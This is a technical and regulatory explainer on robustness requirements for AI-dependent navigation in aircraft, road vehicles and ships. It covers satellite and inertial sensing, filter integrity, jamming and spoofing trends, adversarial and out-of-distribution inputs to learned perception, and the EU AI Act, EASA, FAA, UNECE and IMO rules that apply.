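# Robustness requirements for AI-dependent navigation in safety-critical systems

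## How AI-dependent navigation works and how it fails

A navigation system has to establish where a vehicle is, where it is heading and what lies around it. Aircraft, ships and road vehicles have come to rely on satellites for position, and increasingly on trained models to perceive their surroundings. In AI-dependent navigation, a trained model supplies or checks position, guidance or the perception of surroundings. The model is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data, as when a neural network learns to find runways from thousands of labelled pictures. Such a system has the weaknesses of both radio reception and machine learning. A satellite receiver typically fails because somebody transmits on its frequency, but a neural network can fail in clear weather with no radio interference, for example because the runway has new markings.

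A hypothetical small aircraft lands with camera-based runway guidance. A camera in the nose films the runway, a neural network marks the runway's corners in each image, and conventional software uses the corners to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway. A satellite receiver and an inertial unit also supply position and motion data. A filter combines all of this into one estimate, which drives the guidance that the pilot or autopilot follows. The problems this example illustrates come from real projects.

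### How the sensors find a position

Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) include the American GPS, Europe's Galileo, Russia's GLONASS and China's BeiDou. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time of transmission. The receiver works out how long the signal took and multiplies by the speed of light. Its own clock is inexact, so each measured range contains a clock error:

$$\rho_i = \lVert x - s_i \rVert + c\,b + \varepsilon_i$$

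Here ρ is the measured range to satellite i, s is the satellite's position, x is the receiver's position, b is the receiver's clock error, c is the speed of light, and ε is the error from the atmosphere, reflections and receiver noise. The receiver needs four satellites because there are four unknowns, three coordinates and one clock error. With more than four, it can check whether the ranges agree. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so even a very small shift in a signal's timing can spoil a landing.

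An inertial unit needs no outside signal. Accelerometers measure acceleration, gyroscopes measure rotation, and a computer adds up acceleration to get velocity, then velocity to get position. Measurement errors add up too, so a constant accelerometer error a produces a position error of ½at². An accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by 18 metres after one minute and 450 metres after five. Position errors caused by the gyroscopes grow faster still over such periods, because a small error in the estimated tilt makes part of gravity register as motion. A good unit on an airliner drifts far more slowly than the cheap one a small aircraft is likely to carry.

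A camera measures angles, so computing position from an image requires prior knowledge, such as the runway's dimensions. If a runway is W metres wide and spans w pixels in the image, its distance is roughly fW/w, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 2,000, a 30-metre-wide runway spans 40 pixels from 1,500 metres away and 200 pixels from 300 metres. A one-pixel error in the width shifts the computed distance by about 37 metres in the first case and 1.5 metres in the second. The image positions of the runway's four corners, combined with their surveyed coordinates, give the camera's full position and orientation. This estimate becomes more accurate as the aircraft descends, until the near corners leave the image.

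A lidar sends out laser pulses and times the echoes. Half the travel time multiplied by the speed of light gives the distance to whatever reflected the pulse, and software fits the resulting cloud of points to a stored map. Automated road vehicles often find their position this way. Fog and heavy rain scatter the light. A map made before roadworks changed the road causes errors even in clear weather.

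### How the filter combines them

Most systems use some version of the Kalman filter, which runs in a loop. The inertial unit carries the last estimate forward, and the uncertainty of that estimate grows. When a satellite or camera measurement arrives, the filter compares it with the prediction and moves the estimate part of the way towards it. In one dimension the fraction is

$$K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

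where P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance that the designers assigned to the measurement. Suppose the predicted height has a standard deviation of 4 metres and the camera's height one of 2 metres. Then K = 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. The estimate moves four fifths of the way to the camera's value, and its standard deviation falls to about 1.8 metres. From many such comparisons the filter also estimates the slowly changing errors of the inertial unit, so that the unit drifts less if the satellites disappear.

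All of this depends on R being right, because a wrong measurement with a small R pulls the estimate as hard as a good one. Designers therefore add a gate that discards any measurement too far from the prediction, for example more than three standard deviations, or about 13 metres with the numbers above. The gate rejects a false position that jumps by a kilometre but accepts one that drifts by a metre per update, which then introduces errors into both the estimate and the inertial corrections.

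*GNSS Spoofing* (2023), from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, describes an unexpected "infection" of inertial systems by false satellite data on aircraft in service. Designers had prepared those systems and the flight management computers for the loss of a GPS signal, but not for a deliberately false one. ICAO's July 2025 paper *Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS) Radio Frequency Interference (RFI)* gives 2030 as the expected completion date for work on a concept that would prevent individual airborne systems from corrupting one another.

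### Where the learned components sit

Most of the learned components proposed for aircraft process camera images. Waller's presentation for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists uses including visual landing, runway incursion detection, visual traffic detection and obstacle detection on drone delivery pads. A runway detector locates the runway's corners, which are used directly to estimate the aircraft's position. A traffic detector triggers a warning or an avoiding manoeuvre without changing the position estimate, so its misses never appear as position errors.

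Other learned components match sensor data with a map, comparing the ground below with stored terrain or imagery to find where the two agree. Terrain matching is older than modern neural networks and can use plain correlation. A learned version replaces the hand-written comparison with a network trained to recognize the same landscape in summer and under snow. ICAO is studying terrain matching, star tracking and magnetic navigation as possible sources of position that do not depend on satellites.

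A model can also classify satellite signals as genuine or false. *No signal left behind* (2026), from the European Space Agency, describes an example that the agency supports. The Swiss company onocoy, which is building a network of GNSS reference stations, simulated and collected false signals and used them to train a model to distinguish false signals from genuine ones. The model is for ground stations, and validation is left to a possible later phase. In an aircraft, such a classifier would determine whether the filter used a satellite position. A false alarm would deprive the aircraft of a good sensor, and a missed detection would let the filter use a bad one.

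### Accuracy, integrity, continuity and availability

Accuracy is the size of the ordinary error, usually the value the error stays below 95% of the time. Integrity is how far a user can trust the output, including whether a timely warning comes when the user must not rely on it. Engineers express it as the probability that the error exceeds the tolerable limit without a warning within a set time. Continuity is the probability that a system working at the start of an operation completes it without an unplanned interruption. Availability is the share of time the system meets those requirements when a user wants to begin an operation.

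A navigation system can score very well on accuracy and still be too unsafe to fly with. For example, a camera-based system might place the aircraft within a metre on 99 approaches but line it up with the parallel taxiway on the hundredth.

Integrity depends on a quantity that the aircraft can compute in flight, because nobody on board knows the true position error. This quantity is the protection level, a bound on the error that the system continually updates from the satellite geometry, the assumed size of the measurement errors and the risk that designers may accept. The system compares it with the alert limit, a fixed value for the largest error that the operation tolerates. Normally the true error is smaller than the protection level, and the protection level is smaller than the alert limit. When reception worsens, the protection level rises, and once it exceeds the alert limit the system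 must withdraw its guidance. The true error may still be small, so the crew loses the service but is warned. The dangerous case is when the true error far exceeds the alert limit while the protection level stays below it, because the system then continues to give guidance without a warning.

Jamming tends to increase the protection level, the calculated bound on position error. Spoofing can leave the protection level small while the actual error is large, because the calculation assumes a range of errors that spoofed signals need not follow. A neural network that marks the wrong strip of tarmac with high confidence produces the same failure. Designers of satellite navigation can base their assumed errors on decades of monitoring, but for a network's errors they have a test set, and the resulting bound is reliable only to the extent that the test set resembles the next approach. Bounding these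 errors is probably the hardest part of bringing a learned component into a system with a numerical safety target.

### Radio interference

Satellite signals are very faint when they arrive. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025) reproduces measurements by states around the Baltic, which put satellite signals between −160 and −130 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) and interference between about −120 and −80 dBm. Because each ten-decibel increase multiplies power by ten, the interference was about 10 to 100,000 times as powerful as even the strongest of these satellite signals.

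Jamming is radio interference that drowns out the satellite signal, so the receiver can no longer compute its position. Spoofing transmits false satellite signals that make the receiver compute the wrong position or time. Meaconing receives genuine signals and rebroadcasts them. This adds the same delay to every range measurement, so the receiver treats the delay as clock error and computes the position of the rebroadcaster's receiving antenna instead of its own. Authenticating the navigation message does not detect meaconing, because the rebroadcast message is genuine.

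Crews usually notice jamming at once. Spoofing is harder to spot and sometimes triggers no cockpit warning, according to the *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association. Alnadaf (2026), in *Global Developments related to GNSS RFI*, adds that the receiver may not detect spoofing either. IATA also lists non-hostile causes of interference, such as faulty television transmitters, solar storms and reflections from buildings.

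Interference with a satellite receiver affects more than the aircraft's position fix, because much of the other equipment takes its position and time from the same receiver. ICAO describes displaced maps, false ground-proximity warnings and broken data links. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover, so an aircraft jammed during cruise may still lack satellite position when it starts its approach.

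### How common interference has become

The most detailed official figures cover six flight information regions, the blocks of airspace into which states divide air traffic services, around the Baltic. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden gave ICAO monthly counts of affected flights, which rose from 23,438 in January 2025 to 41,282 in April and totaled about 122,600 over the four months. The affected share of flights rose from around 7.5% in May 2024 to around 27.4% in April 2025. The complainants produced these figures themselves from the position quality that aircraft broadcast. The International Telecommunication Union's radio board had separately concluded in March 2025 that measurements placed the source inside Russia. ICAO's assembly then backed a resolution condemning the interference (The Star, *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation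 jamming*, 2025).

The problem extends far beyond the Baltic. On 25 November 2026, EASA (2026) listed 43 mainly affected regions for the previous seven days and 49 for the previous thirty, from Helsinki to Yangon. EASA uses a value between 0 and 11 that each aircraft broadcasts. A value of 11 means the position is good to within 7.5 metres, and 0 means the uncertainty exceeds 20 nautical miles. EASA treats 7 as the border between good and bad values and calculates the proportion of aircraft with bad ones. This works well for detecting jamming, but a spoofed receiver can broadcast a wrong position with a good value, so EASA also looks for physically impossible speeds between successive positions.

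IATA counted about 1.5 million GPS signal losses in about 30.7 million recorded flights between August 2021 and December 2025. The rate per thousand flights rose from 28.1 in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and, provisionally, 57.1 in 2025. Pilots' incident reports give a far lower rate of 0.77 interference events per thousand flights between January 2023 and September 2024, according to IATA's *GPS Signal Interference* (2025). The ratio of fifty or more between the two rates is rough, because the two programmes cover different flights and one flight can lose the signal several times. Even so, estimates of exposure based on pilot reports alone will be far too low.

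Data on spoofing is more limited. The Baltic states' submission to ICAO attributes 293 spoofed flights between November 2024 and February 2025 to one transmitter at Rostov, with false positions in a circle around the city. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, a Honeywell executive says EASA counted 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach. The EASA figures are second-hand, but if the share on approach is right, it matters a good deal for aircraft that use satellites to land.

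Counts of aircraft affected by GPS interference can depend heavily on the counting method. On the evening of 9 November 2026, probable jamming affected the southern North Sea and surrounding countries for about twenty minutes. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026) reports that figure from one analysis of tracking data, IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) reports around 50 from another, and LBC's *Russian warship suspected of jamming GPS on 140 flights off UK coast* reports about 140 from a third. British air traffic control received no pilot reports. Seven aircraft bound for Amsterdam Schiphol reported trouble, and all landed safely with help from controllers.

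EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference will persist for the foreseeable future, whatever diplomacy achieves. This assumption matters more for requirements than any single count of interference events, and designers should treat interference as an ordinary operating condition.

### Disturbances of the learned component

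The mildest disturbance is sensor noise, such as grain in a dusk image, blur from vibration, or a raindrop on the lens. It slightly degrades the image, but the scene is still similar to those the system was trained on.

Designers state an operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which they intend a learned component to work. For the landing camera, this might cover paved runways of certain widths, daylight, a minimum visibility and a band of approach angles. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the data on which the model was trained. The two ideas are easy to confuse, but an input can be inside the ODD and still be OOD. If the ODD includes winter but the training images contained no runway under thin snow, the network's output for such a runway is close to a guess, even though the aircraft is flying as its manual permits.

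A standard detector computes scores for any image it receives and cannot reject one unless designers add that function. A runway detector, for example, may return four plausible corners and a high score for a straight stretch of motorway.

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered or staged to make a model err, by changing pixels in the data or by placing paint, posters or lights in the camera's view. Unlike random noise, these changes can be chosen to reinforce each other. In a linear step that sums n pixels with weights of similar size, random changes partly cancel, so their total effect grows with √n. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the sign of each change so that they all push the sum the same way, and the effect grows with n. For a million pixels, the attacker's changes have about a thousand times the effect of random noise of the same size. Real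 networks are not linear, but many are nearly linear over small changes, so good performance under random noise is weak evidence that a model will withstand a deliberate attack.

### Robustness, resilience and stability

Robustness means maintaining the required performance when inputs or conditions are disturbed. For a radio receiver, an interference mask sets how much interference power the receiver must withstand at each frequency while still performing as required. For the landing camera, robustness means the guidance stays within its limits in rain or low sun.

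EASA uses "stability" more narrowly, to mean that small expected changes in input, such as sensor noise, do not change the output unacceptably. If slight image grain moves a detected runway corner by a fraction of a pixel, the detector is stable on that image, but if the corner jumps to the taxiway, it is not. A stable detector can still be wrong, for example if it marks the same motorway as a runway in every frame.

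Resilience means limiting the harm of a disturbance and recovering from it. The aircraft whose camera ices over is resilient if the system detects the problem, warns the pilot in time for a go-around and restores guidance when the lens clears. Published documents do not always distinguish resilience from robustness. EASA and EUROCONTROL classify a planned requirement that receivers recover after leaving the affected area as robustness. Under the definitions used here, it is a resilience requirement, because a receiver could meet it even if it failed completely inside the jammed area.

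### Why a trained model does not fit the software rules

Approval of conventional aviation software depends on traceability. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers break system requirements down into software requirements, write code for each, and record the links between requirements and code in both directions. A reviewer can then trace any line of code to the requirement it serves. Developers also measure which code their requirement-based tests exercise. Code that no test reaches is a sign that a test or requirement is missing, or that the code should not be there.

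The code that runs the runway detector's neural network is short and repetitive. It multiplies, adds, applies a simple function and passes the result on. Every line traces to a requirement such as "compute this layer", and a test with a single image gives almost complete code coverage, but developers learn almost nothing from it about how well the detector finds runways. The detector's behavior depends on its weights, often millions of numbers set during training, and no reviewer can trace any one of them to a requirement such as "find the runway in rain".

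Nobody can write down in terms of pixels what a runway looks like, so the training images serve as that part of the specification. If they include no wet runways, the specification is incomplete, and code review will not reveal the omission. A network with frozen weights normally gives the same output for the same image, so randomness is not the problem. The existing rules still suit the filter, the gate and the code that executes the network. For the weights themselves, a developer needs evidence about the data, the training and the network's behaviour on images not used in training. EASA intends to address this need with its planned learning assurance process.

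## Finding which rules apply in aviation, road transport and shipping

A developer of AI-dependent navigation works with binding texts, means of compliance and voluntary standards. A binding text is a law or regulation, and a product that breaches it cannot get approval. A means of compliance is a method an authority accepts for showing that a product meets a requirement. A developer may propose another method but must persuade the authority that it works equally well. A voluntary standard comes from an industry or standards body and has no legal force unless a law, an authority or a contract requires its use.

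For conventional aviation software, the airworthiness rules require safe systems but leave the method open. RTCA, an industry body, wrote the standard DO-178C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts in an advisory circular. EASA accepts the European equivalent in a matching document. Almost every developer follows the standard because arguing for an alternative is slow and expensive. For learned components, the general law exists, but as of December 2026 most of the documents that would connect it to daily engineering work are drafts.

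The search for applicable rules works best when it starts from the product rather than the technology. A developer first establishes which authority has to approve the product and under which regulation, then finds the means of compliance that authority accepts, and finally the standards those documents cite. The developer also needs to check the status of each document with the body that issues it, because target dates in this field slip and press reports sometimes announce rules too early.

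The small aircraft with the landing camera needs a type certificate. In Europe, EASA issues it under Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's basic aviation law. Early in the project, EASA fixes a certification basis, the list of requirements for that design. If a feature is too novel for the existing specifications, EASA can add special conditions to the list, and the FAA can do the same. A developer may therefore face binding requirements for a neural network before any general rule on neural networks exists. Special conditions apply only to that project, so the next applicant cannot count on getting the same ones.

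### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. An AI system in a vehicle is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party approval under the EU product laws listed in Annex I.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and redefined "safety component" to cover components whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, as well as those whose failure would endanger people or property. AI that serves only convenience or performance optimisation does not count, unless its failure would be dangerous. The landing camera is a safety component, since a wrong runway position can cause a crash. A model that suggests a fuel-saving cruise altitude probably is not, although that depends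 on what a bad suggestion would cause.

The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain consistent performance in these areas throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15* summary explains that providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems should also be resilient to errors, inconsistencies and faults. The article mentions technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve this. An example would be an inertial unit that carries the aircraft through a go-around after the camera fails.

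Article 15 sets no numerical levels, so a developer who has to specify a failure rate will have to derive it from a safety target. The "appropriate" level for a parking aid is far below that for an automatic landing, and the article leaves the technical side of measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission has to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against performance disruptions, and examines how hard the provisions may be to implement given the findings of machine learning research.

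The Act also divides disturbances by cause. Errors, faults and inconsistencies come under robustness in paragraph 4, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity in paragraph 5. A raindrop on the lens and an attacker's printed pattern beside the runway are therefore likely to fall under different standards, even if they move the detected corner by the same amount. Machine learning researchers often use "robustness" for both, so when a supplier claims that its model is robust, it is worth asking whether the claim covers attacks.

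Paragraph 5 lists adversarial examples, data poisoning (manipulating the training data), model poisoning (manipulating a pre-trained component), confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It requires measures against them "where appropriate", so a developer could argue that a given attack is irrelevant. The list omits radio interference, and its examples all concern models and data. Spoofing might still fall under the paragraph's general wording, which covers attempts by outsiders to alter a system's output by exploiting a vulnerability.

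### Why aviation has its own route

None of this directly binds the manufacturer of the landing camera. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Section B covers sectors with long-established approval systems of their own, including civil aviation, motor vehicles and marine equipment. Under the amended Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 15 is not one of them.

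The EU AI Act's *Article 108* (2024) links the Act to aviation by adding a paragraph to the articles of Regulation 2018/1139 that empower the Commission to make detailed aviation rules. When the Commission uses these powers for AI safety components, it must take into account Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which contains Article 15. This duty applies to the Commission and affects manufacturers only once the Commission has adopted such a rule.

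According to the recitals of the July amendment, the Commission must respect the technical and regulatory features of civil aviation and must not interfere with its existing governance, conformity assessment and enforcement. The engineering case for this is fairly strong, because EASA approves an aircraft as a whole, and a camera that had passed a separate AI assessment might still be unsafe with a particular autopilot. But "take into account" is a weaker instruction than "apply", and aviation does not yet have its own version of Article 15.

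Article 108 originally left out several parts of aviation law. The amendment adds the same instruction to seven more articles of Regulation 2018/1139, including those on air operations and aerodromes. EASA's terms of reference for its AI rulemaking had given aerodromes as an example of a domain outside Article 108, which is no longer the case. The duty that applies to the aircraft's camera now also applies to a ground-based system that uses a trained model to detect vehicles on a runway. The Act makes equivalent changes to the laws on marine equipment (Article 105) and motor vehicles (Articles 107 and 109).

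Articles 102 to 110, which contain all these changes, have applied since 27 July 2026. The July amendment postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, because standards and national authorities were not ready. These requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in Annex I products. However, no duty under Article 15 begins for aircraft manufacturers in August 2028. For machinery, which the amendment moved into Section B, the Commission must have AI requirements in application by 2 August 2028, but the provisions on aviation contain no comparable date.

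### The draft standard on AI cybersecurity

European standards usually supply the detail that EU product law omits. If the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to that standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. The standard for Article 15(5) is CEN-CENELEC's draft *prEN 18282*. The European standards bodies submitted it to enquiry, the stage at which national members comment, on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025. In June 2026 the catalogue listed it as not harmonised, with a publication date of 12 January 2027. As of December 2026, building a product to it does not create a presumption of conformity.

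The draft's structure is already useful. For adversarial attacks, it groups the measures under prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. A clause on adversarial testing requires developers to identify the relevant attacks, design and run the tests, and state what the attacker knows, because an attacker who knows the network's weights is far more effective. Another clause covers acceptance criteria.

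Under the standard, a provider can use alternative measures where a technique is not reasonably attainable, provided the technical documentation justifies the choice. The introduction states that the standard does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks. The scope excludes conventional IT security, and also robustness against rain or low sun, which the same committee is addressing separately. For aircraft, the standard will remain voluntary after publication unless EASA accepts it as a means of compliance. A developer of the landing camera could reasonably use its clauses on attacks as a checklist, but should not expect EASA to treat a completed checklist as sufficient.

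### EASA's documents

EASA (2026) sorts AI applications into levels by the role people keep. Level 0 covers automation of information that is not linked to decisions, and Level 1 covers AI that assists a person. At Level 2, the system makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight. At Level 3, it works with limited or no human intervention in real time.

The landing camera's level depends on how its output is used. If the display shows the computed approach path and the pilot flies the aircraft, the system looks like Level 1. If the output drives the autopilot while the pilot supervises, Level 2 is more likely. In an aircraft with nobody on board, the same network would belong to Level 3. The level is a poor guide to the severity of an error, because a misleading display in fog can kill people just as an autopilot can. The safety assessment accounts for severity.

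EASA sets out its technical thinking in Concept Papers, which are non-binding guidance. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (explicit rules and logic). EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Issue 03 is the last Concept Paper planned in the agency's current AI roadmap.

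Rulemaking task RMT.0742 is meant to turn this guidance into rules. Its terms of reference divide the work into a general framework for trustworthy AI, generic means of compliance and guidance, and adaptations to the rules of each aviation domain. EASA published the draft framework for consultation on 10 November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. Comments were open for three months, according to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the group that helped write the draft included the FAA, Boeing, Thales and Amazon.

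EASA describes the contents of the NPA as "detailed specifications", which in its system are soft law that the agency issues itself. They become binding for a product when an implementing rule or a certification basis refers to them. A second NPA is to incorporate the generic framework into the regulations for each aviation domain. EASA planned it for 2026, but its September overview of its AI work mentions only NPA 2025-07. Until that incorporation is complete, developers can use the framework to see what EASA is likely to ask for, but they are not obliged to comply with it.

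A developer of a camera that assists a pilot should start with Issue 2 and NPA 2025-07, because RMT.0742 builds on Issue 2 and the NPA prepares industry for requirements at Levels 1 and 2. The newest document may not be the best guide to the coming rules. A designer of an aircraft that lands without a pilot has only Proposed Issue 03, which EASA calls exploration. EASA's objectives for robustness and stability belong with the specification of the learned component.

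EASA's September paper also covers AI tools that are not installed in the aircraft. Suppose a developer uses a model to label runway corners in training images. The tool may need no qualification if people check every label independently, but if the labels go into training unchecked, EASA expects the tool to be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Projects that concentrate on the network in the aircraft can easily overlook this requirement, and automatic labelling is common because labelling thousands of images by hand is tedious.

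### ED-324/ARP6983 and the FAA

The industry standard closest to a DO-178C for learned components is a joint project of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, and its American partner, SAE International. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. They formed their joint committee in 2019.

EUROCAE opened the draft for comment in August 2025, and its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) set mid-September as the end date. In the same month SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to an FAA meeting, gave a publication target of June 2026. The committee missed that target, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, use cases and an analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning have targets in June 2027. A separate report on information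 security for AI-based systems is also a draft.

ED-324 is easiest to find by number, because its title keeps changing. It was described as a process standard in the August 2025 consultation notice, as guidelines in that month's presentation, and as "considerations" on the October 2026 page. ED-324 will be voluntary even after publication, but it will matter in practice if EASA and the FAA recognise it as a means of compliance, as they did with DO-178C. This is plausible because both authorities have followed related work closely, but neither has to accept the whole text, and either can attach conditions.

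The FAA has not made a special rule for AI, but its general position, set out in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024, is that AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in operation, from learning AI, which continues to adapt. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's concern that adaptation may degrade performance and weaken the original safety case. The landing camera has frozen weights, so it is learned AI. The FAA also holds the system designer and the AI developer responsible, so they cannot use the model's unexpected behaviour as a defence.

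In practice, an American applicant deals with the FAA project by project. Unmanned Airspace reported in its account of the roadmap that the FAA expected to issue a policy statement in late 2024 asking applicants to disclose any use of AI and to discuss a certification path early. The agency intended to be directly involved in these projects because of their "novel or unusual nature", a phrase that echoes the legal test for special conditions.

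Existing airworthiness rules still apply in full, but it remains unsettled what evidence would show that a machine-learning system meets them. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring the safety of such systems cannot rely on traditional design assurance. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, likewise describes uncertainty about how to certify these applications with confidence. A developer planning to sell in both the US and Europe would benefit from showing both authorities the same assurance plan before collecting training data that one of them might reject.

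### Road vehicles

International vehicle rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply a UN Regulation recognise one another's approvals. The relevant regulation depends largely on who is driving. UN Regulation 171 covers assistance systems under a driver's constant supervision, and Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping; both are in force. In the EU, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 also provides a route to approval for fully automated vehicles.

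The new text, UN Regulation 185, covers automated driving systems that perform the whole driving task. WP.29 adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) then reported that it would probably enter into force in about a month, but the United Nations' formal notification (2026), dated 30 July 2026, allows six months for objections. Unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. In December 2026 it is still a draft, and manufacturers cannot obtain approval under it.

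The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that collects vehicle rulemaking documents. It requires the system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They support the case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials. The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data.

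A competent driver whose satnav fails in a tunnel keeps steering by looking at the road. If an automated car is compared with that driver, its manufacturer would struggle to argue that jamming excuses leaving the lane, however the car determines its position. UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity, which is binding, already covers deliberate attacks, and its annex of threats mentions spoofed GNSS messages.

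The United States and China do not use the 1958 agreement. They belong to a 1998 agreement under which countries develop common technical regulations and then adopt them through national law. WP.29 worked on a parallel text on automated driving, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the two texts as WP.29/2026/137 and WP.29/2026/139. A developer has to check which text the target market uses and whether national law has adopted it. Under either text, whether a driverless car may use a particular road still depends on traffic law.

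Two ISO documents provide much of the engineering method, and both are voluntary. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. For example, a camera working as designed may still mistake a low sun on wet asphalt for a lane marking. The standard calls such circumstances triggering conditions and sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers try to reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the design, and the unknown ones by searching and testing. Cybersecurity threats are outside the standard's scope, so an ISO 21448 analysis would cover the loss of satellite signals in a tunnel but not a loss caused by a jammer.

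ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, takes a similar approach to AI in road vehicles, including training data and errors in a model's outputs. A PAS, or publicly available specification, requires less consensus to publish than a full standard. ISO must review it within three years and can extend it only once before converting or withdrawing it. Contracts and safety cases can refer to either document, and an approval authority may well expect a manufacturer to explain why it used neither.

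UNECE's expert group on AI in vehicles is also preparing a reference document on risks and mitigations. The document creates no duties, but regulators are likely to use it when they write or interpret duties. France submitted comments on 1 June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *Comments on AI-09-06* (2026) summarises. France wanted to keep two entries in the table of risks: adversarial input manipulation and unreliable uncertainty estimation (when a model's stated confidence does not match how often it is right).

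The disagreement about lack of robustness was over the mitigations. France preferred the secretariat's wording for these, as it did for black-box behaviour and for overfitting and underfitting, where a model follows its training data too closely or too loosely. It also wanted to delete an industry proposal that explained mitigations in an annex, until the group had decided how much detail the mitigations table should contain.

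Such a list should probably include adversarial manipulation, although there is a reasonable case for leaving it out, since Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to manage cyber threats and duplicate duties cause confusion. Regulation 155 grew out of concern about networks and software, whereas a printed pattern on a road sign requires no intrusion into the vehicle. If the AI document omitted the risk, the security and perception teams could each regard the pattern as the other's problem, and neither would test for it.

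### Ships

The Maritime Safety Committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code) in 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). A ship's flag state may still require its use through national law.

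According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which is based on an advanced draft, the Code applies to ships under remote or autonomous control, even with crew on board. The draft defines autonomous ships as ones whose equipment or systems can demonstrably operate without human assistance. A conventional ship with a camera that only helps the officer on watch spot small boats would probably fall outside this definition, even though part of its lookout depends on a learned component.

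According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, Parts I and II of the Code contain prescriptive provisions and Part III contains goal-based ones. A prescriptive rule might require a certain type of radar. A goal-based rule states what the ship must achieve and lets the designer choose the equipment, but the designer must convince the flag state that the ship meets the goal. Goal-based rules suit camera and lidar systems for which no equipment standard exists, but the hardest question is how much evidence is enough, and each flag state must decide that instead of the rule-maker.

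The demands on navigation and sensing come partly from older law, because the Code applies in addition to the mandatory conventions. The SOLAS convention on safety at sea requires a receiver for a satellite or ground-based radio navigation system that can fix the ship's position automatically throughout the voyage. The collision regulations require a proper lookout by sight, hearing and all available means. An autonomous ship has no officer on the bridge, so its cameras, microphones, radar and software must keep the lookout. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* reports that the Code also emphasises risk assessment, robust system design, cybersecurity and the integration of remote operations centres.

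In the committee's discussions, governments also identified areas where they thought the Code was incomplete or untested. Some thought it did not adequately cover connectivity and network governance, which matter for a ship whose fallback is a person ashore. In the debate on certificates, delegations wanted the ship's records to state the functional characteristics and operational limits of its control systems. These limits serve roughly the same purpose for a ship as an ODD does for the landing camera.

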